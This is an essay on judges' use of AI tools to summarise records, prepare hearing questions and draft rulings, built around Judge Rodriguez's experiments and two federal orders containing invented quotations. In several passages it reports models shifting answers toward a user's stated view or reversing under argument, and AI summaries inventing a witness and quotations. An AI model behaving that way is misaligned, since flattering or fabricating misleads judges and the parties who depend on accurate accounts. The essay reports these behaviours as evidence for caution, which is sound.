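A wrong date can hurt either side. If the chronology uses 28 March, an employer may have to defend a claim that was filed too late. But if the letter of 3 March had said only that the company was considering job cuts, a tool that labelled it "termination" could make a valid claim look late, and the worker could lose without a trial.

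The harm a bad entry does depends on the hearing. At a scheduling conference, the judge can ask the lawyers when the worker learned of the dismissal, but the judge needs to read the letter before ruling that a claim is late.

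## Summarising the parties' claims and searching the evidence

In the age discrimination suit that Rodriguez described to Wu, he would upload everything filed with the motion for summary judgment and ask the AI tool for statements that "appear discriminatory". To answer, the tool has to find passages in the evidence and judge what they mean. For the summary of claims he gets before a hearing, it has to restate what each side argues. A tool may do one of these tasks well and the other badly, and the judge has to check each differently.

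### Restating, finding and judging

Restating a claim means reporting a party's position without deciding whether it is right. In the earlier invented case of the Texas worker, the worker argues that the dismissal was because of age, and the employer argues that the worker filed the charge too late. Nearly everything the summary needs is in the complaint, the motion and the response, so a judge can check it against those three documents. A typical mistake would be to write that the supervisor dismissed the worker, when the complaint alleges only that the supervisor influenced the manager who did.

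Searching the evidence means finding every passage on a subject, and those passages may be anywhere in a stack of depositions and emails. Besides the supervisor's remark about "new blood", the file might contain an email in which someone asks how long the worker "plans to keep going" and a review that describes the worker as "set in his ways". As with a chronology, checking the passages the tool found won't reveal the ones it missed.

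The judge has to decide what the passages prove. "New blood" might mean younger staff or just new staff, and the remark's weight also depends on who made it and when. If the supervisor denies making it, the judge is not supposed to decide which witness to believe at summary judgment, so a useful answer from the AI would give both accounts.

Rodriguez asks for statements that "appear" discriminatory, which leaves him to decide whether they are. But the tool still selects which remarks seem discriminatory enough to include. A judge could rely less on that selection by asking for every statement about the worker's age, retirement, energy or length of service, with the speaker, date and page. The list would contain more irrelevant remarks, but the judge could skip those.

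*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives some evidence that a language model's skill at one task does not carry over to another. The researchers gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the part where candidates write a judgment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates, parties and procedural steps with more than 97 percent accuracy, but the models' average accuracy on substantive analysis was below 40 percent. That gap has probably narrowed, since the models in Posner's later experiment on choosing the governing law made no mistakes. Still, a judge who finds every date in a summary correct should not assume the reasoning is equally good.

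*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of language models on judges' tasks, treats "adjudicative overreach" as a fault, meaning that a model makes a decision reserved for the judge when it should be assisting. By this standard, a model can list the supervisor's remarks, but it overreaches if it concludes that they prove bias.

### The curbside voting summaries

Rodriguez's published experiment used the record of *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, in which advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged about two dozen provisions of S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. He has not published a test on an employment case. He tried *La Union del Pueblo Entero* without a jury, so he had to write the findings of fact himself. The case later reached the federal appeals court for Texas, which commented on a judge's use of AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments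 on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript, according to the judge's article, *Judging AI*. JetStream's *AI Advisory*, however, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, apparently about the same case, that mentions "hundreds of thousands of exhibits" and a 140-page opinion. Bloomberg Government puts the judge's findings and conclusions at 130 pages.

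In 2024, Rodriguez told Bloomberg Law that he planned to publish a comparison of how well and how quickly an AI tool, young lawyers and law students did the work, according to beSpacific's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*. His article the next year is less systematic than that plan suggests. It prints one pair of summaries, describes two requests for findings of fact, and gives his opinion of the results.

The two summaries explain curbside voting, which allows people to vote outside the polling place if they cannot enter without help or without risking their health. An intern who knew the case wrote one, and Merlin, the e-discovery product, generated the other in seconds from a simple request.

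The intern's summary describes the process step by step in one paragraph. The voter presses a button to call an election worker and often waits briefly. The worker checks the voter's identification and registration, and a private helper must sign an oath. When a voting machine becomes available, the worker wheels it out to the vehicle. The process can take more than 45 minutes. All of the summary's citations are to pages 704 to 709 of the trial transcript.

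Merlin's summary is several paragraphs long and cites trial and deposition testimony. It covers who may vote curbside, how the process works, the training of election workers in Harris County and the security of the ballots. It also explains how curbside voting differs from drive-through voting, which Harris County offered to all its voters in November 2020.

The comparison was uneven because Rodriguez had asked the intern to use one witness's testimony from one day, while Merlin could search the whole record. The intern's witness may never have mentioned who is eligible, so it would be unfair to fault the intern for leaving that out. But Merlin also had the pages the intern used, and its summary, as printed in the article, cites none of them. The summary omits both the 45 minutes and the helper's oath, which could matter in a challenge to an election law.

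In Merlin's summary, the security of curbside voting "is considered to be on par with" voting inside, but the only support is six lines from one person's deposition. This wording could easily lead a judge to mistake one witness's opinion for a fact that both sides accept.

Rodriguez found the intern's summary a bit more focused and Merlin's slightly more general. He thought the intern's would have been more useful for copying into a draft opinion. He used Merlin's to find the relevant evidence, and where it seemed shallow, his chambers clicked on the citations for more detail. This is a sensible way to use the summary, because the judge relies on the testimony itself.

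### Two requests for findings of fact

Rodriguez next tested Merlin on Section 7.04 of S.B. 1, which restricts some paid canvassing in the presence of a mail ballot. The plaintiffs argued that the section was too broad and discouraged free speech. Rodriguez had already published his own findings, and he left them out of the uploaded files to avoid biasing the result.

He wrote the first request with help from Merlin's staff, asking for a legal opinion that would identify the parties, outline the history of the case, assess the effect of the restriction, decide who had standing (the right to bring the claim) and evaluate the merits. Merlin used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,685 summaries covering all the uploaded documents, and then an answer based on those summaries. A detail missing from the summaries is therefore unlikely to reach the answer.

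Only two or three of the answer's 12 pages were relevant. Much of the rest concerned other provisions of S.B. 1 or parties who had not challenged Section 7.04, including some the court had already dismissed from the case. Even the relevant parts were often vague. For example, it included Mi Familia Vota's concern about accusations of "vote harvesting" during its outreach, but not which activities the group meant or whether it had changed them.

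Rodriguez thinks this happened partly because of how lawyers question witnesses. The lawyers asked how the restriction affected the witnesses' dealings with voters, and often asked about other provisions too, but did not name the legal theory behind each question. Merlin therefore had to work out which answers supported the free speech claim, using legal reasoning that was not in the transcript.

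For the second request, he asked only for findings of fact and set out what he wanted under five headings. Merlin produced 10 pages, "with impressive results", including specific examples of harm. The Texas American Federation of Teachers had cut back its canvassing and switched to texts, letters and phone calls. The Texas Alliance for Retired Americans had stopped setting up information tables while mail ballots were out.

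The changes to the request correspond closely to the faults in the first answer:

| Fault in the 12-page answer | New instruction | What the judge had to know |
|---|---|---|
| It discussed other parts of S.B. 1 | Describe Section 7.04 and call it the "Canvassing Restriction" | Which provision the claim challenged |
| It described parties with no role in the claim | Describe five named plaintiff groups and a list of named officials | Who was challenging the provision and who could enforce it |
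| It was vague about the harm | Cover canvassing, election events and voter assistance, and cite individual witnesses | Which activities the restriction might affect |
| It did not explain why the law discouraged speech | Give examples of confusion about "physical presence" and "compensation" | Which terms were unclear and why that mattered legally |
| Its legal analysis was superficial | Leave out legal conclusions | That Merlin could not search a legal database |

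Rodriguez made all these changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. The instruction about unclear terms is the one most visibly linked to the result. In response, Merlin found that Grace Chimene of the League of Women Voters worried that offering tea, coffee or help with parking might count as compensation. It also found that Keith Ingram of the Texas Secretary of State's office could not say how close two people had to be for an interaction to count as "in-person".

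The second answer still needed checking. Rodriguez prints seven examples of the harm to outreach and calls them accurate. Three concern OCA-Greater Houston and FIEL, which were not among the five plaintiff groups he had named. Two of those three describe harm from concerns about S.B. 1 in general, although the request was about Section 7.04. The testimony may well link the harm to that section, but a judge would have to read it before using either example in a finding about the canvassing restriction.

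Rodriguez could write such detailed instructions because he had sat through the trial and already written his findings. Before a summary judgment hearing, a judge usually knows much less, but could first read the motion and the response to learn who made the decision and which remarks are in dispute. In the invented case, the judge could then ask for everything the supervisor or the manager said about the worker's age or retirement in the year before 3 March 2025, along with any testimony denying or explaining it.

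The wording of the second request also favored the plaintiffs. It asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" their speech and outreach, which assumes that it had. It asked for examples of witnesses who found the law confusing, but not of any who found it clear. This did little harm in an experiment run after the ruling, but the same wording before a hearing could give the judge a one-sided account with good citations. *TriBench-Ko* includes tests for this risk, which it calls overcompliance, meaning that a model shifts its answer toward the user's stated view. A neutral request would ask for testimony both for and against the claim that the groups changed their outreach because of Section 7.04.

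The experiment shows that a better request can greatly improve an answer, but not how accurate such answers usually are. Rodriguez used one case and one tool, Merlin, which ran a 2024 model and has since added newer ones. He judged the results himself, knowing which text came from the software, and he lightly edited both curbside summaries before printing them. He could have compared Merlin's 10 pages with his own findings, but he did not publish a count of errors or omissions, so readers can't tell what those pages missed.

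### What newer tests have found

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) reports a larger test that is closer to a judge's task. Twelve language models summarised 100 civil rights lawsuits from the court documents, with case files ranging from roughly 24,000 to 380,000 words. The researchers compared the models' summaries with existing summaries by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 kinds of information, such as the parties, the legal claims and the court's rulings.

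Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its summaries contained only 55.3 percent of the checklist information in the experts' summaries. Of the checklist information it included, 66.6 percent matched the experts'. A true detail that the expert had left out also counted as a mismatch, so the remaining third was not necessarily false. Dou and colleagues concluded that the models were more likely to omit key information than to make it up.

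The models did well on facts with a single answer, such as the filing date, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1. The five best models scored above 0.6 on basic case information and the legal basis of the claims, but only about 0.4 to 0.5 on the factual background and the court's rulings. They scored below 0.2 on settlements, which appeared in few cases and usually near the end of the documents.

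These results are more encouraging for Rodriguez's summary of claims than for his search for discriminatory remarks. The filings mention the parties and their claims repeatedly, but an important remark may appear only once, deep in a deposition.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist score was also about 10 percent lower for the longest files than for the shortest. The transcript of the voting-rights trial alone is probably about a million words long, more than twice the length of the longest files in the test.

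Dou and colleagues reduced the omissions by having models go through the documents one section at a time and update the checklist after each. The share of information found rose by an average of 28 percentage points over the best models' summaries, but mistakes from early sections often stayed on the list. A judge could similarly ask an AI for relevant remarks in one deposition at a time and then check the combined list.

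A judge could probably get better results now than these scores suggest, because the models tested were from 2025 and newer ones are considerably more capable. Some of the omissions may also have come from writing too little, since most of the leading models wrote only 500 to 800 words about the longest cases, while the experts averaged about 1,200.

Human summaries leave things out too. In its February 2025 study, Vals AI asked lawyers and AI products to summarise 20 documents, one at a time. CoCounsel included 77.2 percent of the points that law firms expected, Harvey Assistant 72.1 percent and the lawyers 50.3 percent. On 30 questions about court transcripts, Harvey Assistant scored 77.8 percent, vLex's Vincent AI 64.8 percent and the lawyers 53.7 percent. The lawyers tended to write short answers, which lowered their scores in a test that counted expected details.

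One question from that study shows why an exhaustive search is difficult. It asked for any text in a contract about disclaimers of warranties. The contract had three such clauses, and none of the AI products found all three. Vals AI noted that the products often stopped after finding one relevant passage. A judge who asks for "any" discriminatory statements could get the clearest one and miss the rest.

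The other question was how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former chief executive of the blood-testing company Theranos, at her deposition. Page 2 lists three. On page 14, two lawyers for the company explain that they also represent her as its chief executive, which makes five. Only Vincent AI connected the two pages. An age discrimination case can require the same kind of connection, for example between a page reporting a manager's remark and a much later one showing that the manager attended the meeting where the company decided to dismiss the employee.

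*TriBench-Ko* gives reason for caution about asking a second AI tool whether the first one's summary is complete. The paper tested 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false questions based on Korean law. In some of them, the models had to judge a summary from which the researchers had removed something legally important. Detecting omissions was one of the models' main weaknesses, and they tended to accept incomplete answers as correct.

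### Checking a summary against the record

Invented testimony is less common than omission in these tests, but it can be more alarming. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a judge wrote that a colleague's AI summary of the facts from a transcript included a witness who had never testified. The account is second-hand and anonymous, and the judge did not name the tool. Another judge in the survey called AI "a huge time saver" for summarising trial transcripts and finding specific testimony, as long as it searches only a fixed set of documents.

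A clerk who checks a record citation would quickly discover an invented witness. Suppose a summary attributes a statement to "Maria Lopez" and cites page 212, lines 4 to 9. A clerk who looks up that page will find someone else testifying, or find that the page doesn't exist. If the page marks answers only with an "A", the clerk has to turn back to where the witness took the oath to see who is testifying. If the summary gives no citation, the clerk can compare its names with the list of witnesses at the front of the transcript, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading the testimony.

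A real citation that supports only part of a sentence is harder to notice. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that described a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited testimony included the $10 million but did not specify life insurance. A clerk who looked only for the number would have approved the citation.

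Farzi and colleagues built a prototype to help lawyers catch such mistakes. A language model first lists the individual facts in a deposition, with page and line numbers. The software then compares the summary with this list, marks weak citations and shows which facts are missing. This could help lawyers find omissions, but the researchers have not published accuracy results. The software also won't flag a missing fact if the model left it off the list.

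The judge can use the parties' briefs to check a search, as well as a chronology, because Rule 56 requires each side to cite the parts of the record that support its position on the facts. If the AI tool's list lacks a remark that the worker's lawyer cited, the judge knows the search was incomplete and can run it again, one deposition at a time.

The tool may also find a remark that neither side cited. The rule allows but does not require the judge to consider it. The employer will have had no reason to respond to it in its brief, so the fair course is for the judge to raise it at the hearing and let both lawyers address it.

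## Preparing questions for the lawyers and looking for weak arguments

Before a hearing, Rodriguez may ask the AI tool to suggest questions for a lawyer or to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. A judge can check a summary against the complaint, but the record doesn't show whether a question is worth asking. The tool's answer is a suggestion about what matters in the case, and it can lead the judge to the wrong issue even if every statement in it is true.

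People with legal training often disagree about which arguments are strong. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Simple Justice's *What Role Should AI Play In Judging?* (2026), a critical reply to the Post's article, calls fake citations only the easiest problems to find. A clerk can look up a citation but has no similar way to check whether a list of weaknesses is good.

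Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard uses AI as a "thought partner". In cases with technical issues, she asks it to suggest questions for the parties based on their briefs. She told ABA Journal that some of the suggestions are "junk", but she finds that evaluating them helps her think.

Using AI to prepare questions works well because a bad question does little harm. If the judge asks it at the hearing, a lawyer can explain in a minute why it is irrelevant. A list of weaknesses in the arguments is riskier because it stays in chambers, and the lawyers can respond only if the judge raises them.

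### Asking about one side or both

Wu mentions weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument only as an example and does not report whether Rodriguez also asks AI for weaknesses in a defendant's argument. Asking about both sides rather than one can make a large difference, as the invented case of the Texas worker illustrates.

If the judge asks only for the weaknesses in the worker's argument, the tool might list four: the worker filed the charge 312 days after the letter of 3 March, the supervisor denies the "new blood" remark, the remark doesn't mention age, and the manager, not the supervisor, signed the letter. Each point is accurate and has a citation, but the judge goes into the hearing with four hard questions for the worker's lawyer and none for the employer's.

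Suppose the judge makes the same request about the employer. According to the letter, head office still has to approve the dismissal, but the employer's motion doesn't give the approval date. That date could decide the motion, because the charge is on time if the 300 days began on or after 15 March. The tool might also find that the manager asked for the supervisor's opinion before writing the letter, which would make the supervisor's remark more important.

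At the first hearing, the worker's lawyer spends most of the time explaining the delay, and the judge hears about head office only if the lawyer thinks to mention it. At the second, the judge asks the employer's lawyer when head office gave approval. If the answer is 20 March, the worker can argue that the charge came on day 295, within the limit. If it is 5 March, the charge was late even on the worker's reading of the letter.

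The one-sided request suits this motion especially poorly. The employer bears the burden at summary judgment, and a list of problems in the worker's case leaves out half of what the judge needs to test the motion.

*The prepared judge* (Butler, 2026), guidance from the Thomson Reuters Institute, recommends telling AI tools to present arguments neutrally and to flag uncertainty. Butler accepts AI-drafted questions for oral argument, but considers it improper delegation to ask AI which party has the stronger argument. Looking for weaknesses falls between the two. A judge who gets five weaknesses for one side and two for the other may conclude that the first side has the weaker case, though the tool may just have had more text to work with. Asking for the three most serious problems on each side avoids this, but the tool may add minor problems to reach three.

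Judges set different limits on AI use. Thomson Reuters' *The judge’s guide to AI adoption without compromising authority* quotes Judge Samuel Thumma of Arizona: "If you wouldn't let a clerk do it, don't let AI do it." Clerks routinely look for weak arguments, so his test would allow a judge to ask AI to do the same. In the same guide, Judge Hilliard rules out AI for any task that involves weighing evidence or applying law to facts, which would seem to exclude looking for weak arguments. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the early-adopter judges using AI* calls the category of routine tasks "slippery to define", and this task is hard to classify.

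### When one side has filed more

Rodriguez's own warning comes from his experiment with Merlin on the voting-rights record. The two sides disagreed about how strictly the court should review the restriction on canvassing. The plaintiffs argued for strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The defendants argued for a more lenient test, *Anderson-Burdick*, which weighs the burden on voters against the state's reasons.

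Merlin applied strict scrutiny, as Rodriguez had in his own ruling, but Rodriguez suspects it did so because the plaintiffs had more briefs. In *Judging AI*, he explains that quantity may matter when a judge weighs evidence, but the number of briefs supporting a legal standard does not affect whether it is the right one. Because Merlin's answer matched his own, he could easily have taken it as confirmation.

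He did not run the request again with equal briefing, so this remains a suspicion, but a plausible one. Merlin worked from summaries of the documents, so more briefs from the plaintiffs would have meant more summaries that mentioned strict scrutiny. Similarly, when a tool retrieves passages, the side that repeats a point more often has more chances to get it into the small set of passages the model reads.

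Repetition can also affect the model once it has the text. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models by giving them documents that opposed their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. Separate documents changed the answer in 63 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model. Paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70 to 77 percent, although they added no new support. Six briefs that make the same argument in slightly different words are much like those paraphrases.

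In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting facts about fictional people and places. The models tended to choose facts attributed to a government or newspaper over those attributed to individuals, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. A model might therefore follow a rule repeated many times in briefs over a different rule stated once in a court order.

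The model's answer may omit the losing position. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 questions with two correct answers each. As the number of documents supporting one answer rose from one to three, standard methods did up to 8 percent worse, because the model increasingly gave that answer and dropped the other. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models given about 1,000 words containing a contradiction almost always reported one version without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction.

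Making more arguments does not always help a side win. Suttle and Lillis had AI models argue both sides of 15 appeals on which real judges had split, then had 20 model versions, including some of the same models, decide them. The side that made more arguments won 43 to 45 percent of the time when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and 55 to 59 percent when the Qwen models were. Making more arguments in one submission differs from filing more briefs that repeat one argument, but the result is a reason to test how volume affects a tool instead of assuming it.

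The order of the documents had a larger effect, though it has no legal relevance. When Suttle and Lillis put the second party first, the largest commercial models picked a different winner in 11 to 18 percent of tests, and one small model did so in 58 percent. These were hard cases, and newer models may be more consistent.

A judge can test for both effects in a few minutes. The judge uploads only the main brief from each side, asks which legal standard applies and why, then repeats the question with the briefs in reverse order and again with all the briefs. If the answer changes, it depended on something other than the law, and the judge should set it aside. An answer that stays the same could still be wrong, because both sides may have missed a recent decision. Rodriguez notes that the legal standards changed during the voting-rights case itself.

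Each run should start in a new conversation. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its first answer, it changed its answer in 11 to 18 percent of trials if the conversation didn't contain that first answer, and in 55 to 66 percent if it did. A judge who gets the tool to change its answer by arguing with it has learned very little about whether the argument is good.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

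Anchoring is the influence that the first number or answer a person sees has on their later judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for or too readily accept information that fits what one already believes.

Rodriguez warns about anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias in *Judging AI*, though he treats the first two as the same thing. It helps to distinguish them because checking citations protects only against automation bias. In the invented case, a judge who opens every link in the list of the worker's weaknesses has avoided automation bias, but may still think of the case as one about a late charge because that was the first item on the list. Confirmation bias would occur if the judge already doubted the worker's claim and stopped looking after reading the list.

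Judges were prone to anchoring and confirmation bias before they used AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites several studies of both biases in judges and jurors. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases influenced their decisions.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating if the score was labeled as an AI's. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If judges behave the same way, they would be more likely to miss some mistakes in an AI memo than in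 a clerk's, but grading student work is very different from hearing a motion.

The largest experiment with judges, reported in Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann's *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. One group got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, about a fifth of the requests asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft the reasoning on its own. The JudgeGPT training made judges more likely to decide first and use the AI only to write up their reasons. That is encouraging about training, but these findings cover what judges asked for and don't measure how often an answer changed a judge's mind.

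Even a trial that measured whether AI changed judges' minds might not predict its effect in Rodriguez's chambers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), a theoretical paper on giving judges algorithmic scores, models a judge's automation bias as depending partly on the trial's design, including which cases come with a score. A judge who sees AI output in a few test cases may treat it differently from one who starts nearly every hearing with it.

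None of these experiments measured whether AI-suggested questions change a hearing. Evidence is also limited outside the United States. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) found that AI use in the courts of England and Wales, including informal use by judges, is growing faster than independent evidence of its effects.

### Reading the briefs before or after the AI output

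Rodriguez usually starts with the AI tool, so he knows what to look for when he opens a large file. Butler also recommends using summaries as a roadmap before deeper analysis. Starting with AI seems reasonable for a timeline, as long as someone checks the important dates.

It is better for a judge to read the briefs before asking an AI tool for questions and weak arguments. People judging mock criminal defendants became less accurate when a supposed AI system gave them wrong advice, and their accuracy fell further when the advice came before they had made their own judgment. A judge who has already written down some questions can also compare them with the tool's list. Questions that appear only on the tool's list may be useful, and those missing from it give some idea of how far to trust the tool.

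Reading first takes longer, but the judge doesn't have to read the whole record. In the invented case, the judge could probably write five questions from the motion, the response and the letter of 3 March. The tool could then search the depositions for anything relevant to those questions.

Reading the briefs before seeing the AI's suggestions helps more against anchoring than against confirmation bias. A judge who has read the briefs may already have a tentative view, and may keep the suggestions that support it and dismiss the rest as junk. To counter this, the judge could ask the AI for the strongest argument against that view. Rodriguez suggests something similar for a later stage, when a judge could use AI to question a draft opinion.

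### A second reader, or a filter on what the judge sees

A judge who has already prepared the case can use the tool as the "extra set of eyes" Rodriguez described and reject a suggestion in a few seconds. But a busy judge might prepare from the list and never think of the question about head office. The lawyers can correct a mistaken question, but they may not realise that the judge has overlooked an issue.

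A clerk's memo carries the same risk, since a clerk also chooses what to put first, may favor one side, and may miss the sentence about head office. This is not usually treated as a reason for judges to stop consulting their clerks. Lat notes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that acting as a judge's sounding board is already part of a law clerk's job.

The reply is largely right, but over a year a judge learns where a clerk tends to err, and a clerk can explain a doubt when asked. A tool's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, as Posner warned. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, which document had most influenced its answer, then compared its response with what happened when each document was removed. The model identified the correct document on 26 percent of the questions.

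A clerk's slant also affects mostly one chambers. Wu reports that trial courts in 10 states and the Michigan Supreme Court use Learned Hand, so any tendency it has to overlook one kind of argument could affect many courts at once, and no single judge would see the pattern.

The tool's one real advantage over the clerk is that it can quickly prepare the case again for the other side, with the briefs in the opposite order, while a clerk who has already formed an opinion can't start over. *Invisible judgments* argues that AI can either hide how a case is framed or help judges see it. A judge who wants to see the framing has to ask for both versions.

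## Drafting the ruling and keeping the decision with the judge

After the hearing, the judge has to decide the motion and usually explain the decision in a written order that sets out the facts, states the law and applies it. Law clerks have often written the first draft. Rodriguez now sometimes has an AI tool write it, but only after he has decided the outcome and only in areas of law he knows well.

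### What Rodriguez has said about drafting

In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez wrote that he "did not (and will not currently)" use generative AI to draft the orders or findings he files in a case. He probably wrote this in the second half of 2025, since the article cites a press release of 11 August 2025 and on 1 December Bloomberg Government described the article as forthcoming. He thought that the tools he had tested could not yet produce an opinion or a substantive order, but that later ones might come closer.

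By the time Rodriguez spoke to Wu, around the end of March 2026, he was using AI to draft some rulings. Jessner and Patterson, the state judges in Los Angeles and Florida, told Wu they also use it to help with rulings and orders. All three said they don't rely on it to decide a case. Patterson described starting from an AI draft and adding facts, case law and findings, much as a judge or clerk might fill out a template for a routine order.

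In the third statement, Rodriguez told Law360 that he does not use AI for any adjudicative tasks. The statement appears in the undated article on how three courts are adopting AI. The article was probably published in spring 2026, because it lists 325 members for the Judicial AI Consortium, which had about 350 by June.

The first two statements are easy to reconcile, because "currently" left room for a change and Rodriguez changed his practice within months. Wu does not report why, but better models are a likely reason, since Rodriguez had run his drafting experiment on a model from 2024.

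The statement to Law360 is consistent with what he told Wu only if "adjudicative" means choosing who wins. He probably meant that, and other early adopters draw the same line. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, some judges interviewed for a project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute had tried drafting opinions with AI, though only after deciding the case independently. But the two statements conflict if adjudication also includes the written reasons. Many people would say it does, because the losing party and the appeals court see the reasons and not the judge's private thinking.

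Rodriguez also requires his staff to clear any new AI tool with him, run AI work through Microsoft Word's editing features, and check AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. The last check should catch an invented precedent, but not a false statement about the evidence.

### Deciding before drafting

Deciding first stops the tool from choosing the winner, but it protects the reasoning less. Suppose the judge in the invented Texas case decides that the worker's charge was late because the 300 days began with the letter of 3 March. The judge then asks the tool to draft an order granting the employer summary judgment. The draft might describe the letter as a final notice of dismissal and omit the letter's sentence about head office approval. It would look right because it matched the judge's decision, but it would leave out the worker's best argument.

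Someone who writes the order without AI has to explain why the letter was final, and will probably reread it and find the sentence about head office. Judges sometimes change their minds at this stage, when reasons that seemed clear at the hearing turn out to be inadequate once written down. A language model can write a fluent order for either side, so a fluent draft is little evidence that the decision was right.

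A judge can keep some of that test by writing a few sentences before asking for a draft, giving the result, the main reasons, and the losing side's best argument with the pages it relies on. The judge can then check whether the draft answers that argument. Asking for a second draft that rules the other way may also help. If the judge can't quickly explain what is wrong with that draft, the case needs more thought.

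In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez suggested using AI only to question a finished draft. A judge who does this keeps the discipline of writing, but presumably saves less time than one who has AI write the draft.

### The orders from Judges Wingate and Neals

Two federal judges issued orders with AI errors in the summer of 2025. The first, Julien Neals of New Jersey, refused on 30 June to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that the plaintiffs had never alleged, including one that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also quoted passages that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and it reported that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them.

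The quotations falsely attributed to the defendants were especially serious because a securities suit of this kind depends on what the company told investors. An invented statement can supply what the plaintiffs have to prove.

According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, a lawyer for CorMedix reported the errors on 22 July in a letter that did not mention AI. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. On 19 August he issued a new one, in which he again refused to dismiss the suit.

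Neals (2025) explained in a letter of 20 October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff only verbally. Draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but chambers had posted this one to the docket before that review. Neals has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the review. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 20 percent of the judges in the survey Rodriguez co-wrote formally prohibit the technology in chambers.

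On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the state law, made factual claims the record did not support and referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The state attorney general's office, which represented the defendants, filed a motion about the errors, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

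Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, chambers had posted an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. A second clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches the judge, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

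Printing the cases would help with errors like those in the CorMedix opinion. Most of the reported errors in Wingate's own order concerned the parties, the evidence and the statute. The second clerk's review would help more with those, but only if that clerk compares the draft with the record.

Wingate's order is the more relevant warning for Rodriguez because the clerk had asked AI to synthesise the docket, which is close to what Rodriguez asks for before a hearing. If a preparation note names the wrong plaintiff, the judge may well notice when the lawyers introduce themselves, but the same mistake in an order can go straight onto the public docket.

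Both judges blamed human error, and a proper review might have caught the mistakes. But in each case the lawyers for one side found them, and the CorMedix opinion had been out for 22 days by then. The parties received false accounts of their own cases, though the judges may well have reached both outcomes themselves. Neals reached the same result in his corrected opinion, and Wingate wrote that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning or the judgment.

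The judges also removed the faulty orders from public view. Both said they did this so that no one would rely on the orders later. Grassley objected that Neals's new opinion never mentioned the old one. Neals replied that a footnote did, and quoted its statement that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Neals was right, but the sentence he quoted mentions neither the errors nor AI.

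Judge Willie Epps of the federal court in western Missouri reviews clerks' drafts much more critically now that the clerks use AI. "I just don't want to be a judge you read about", he explains in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), an account of a judges' panel held by the e-discovery company Everlaw.

### The judiciary's guidance

The federal judiciary sent its judges and staff interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The courts have not published the guidance. The best public description of it is in a letter dated 21 October, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent to Grassley with the two judges' explanations.

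According to the letter, the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and take extreme caution with novel legal questions. Judges and staff remain accountable for any work they do with AI. The guidance also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which people may use its approved tools.

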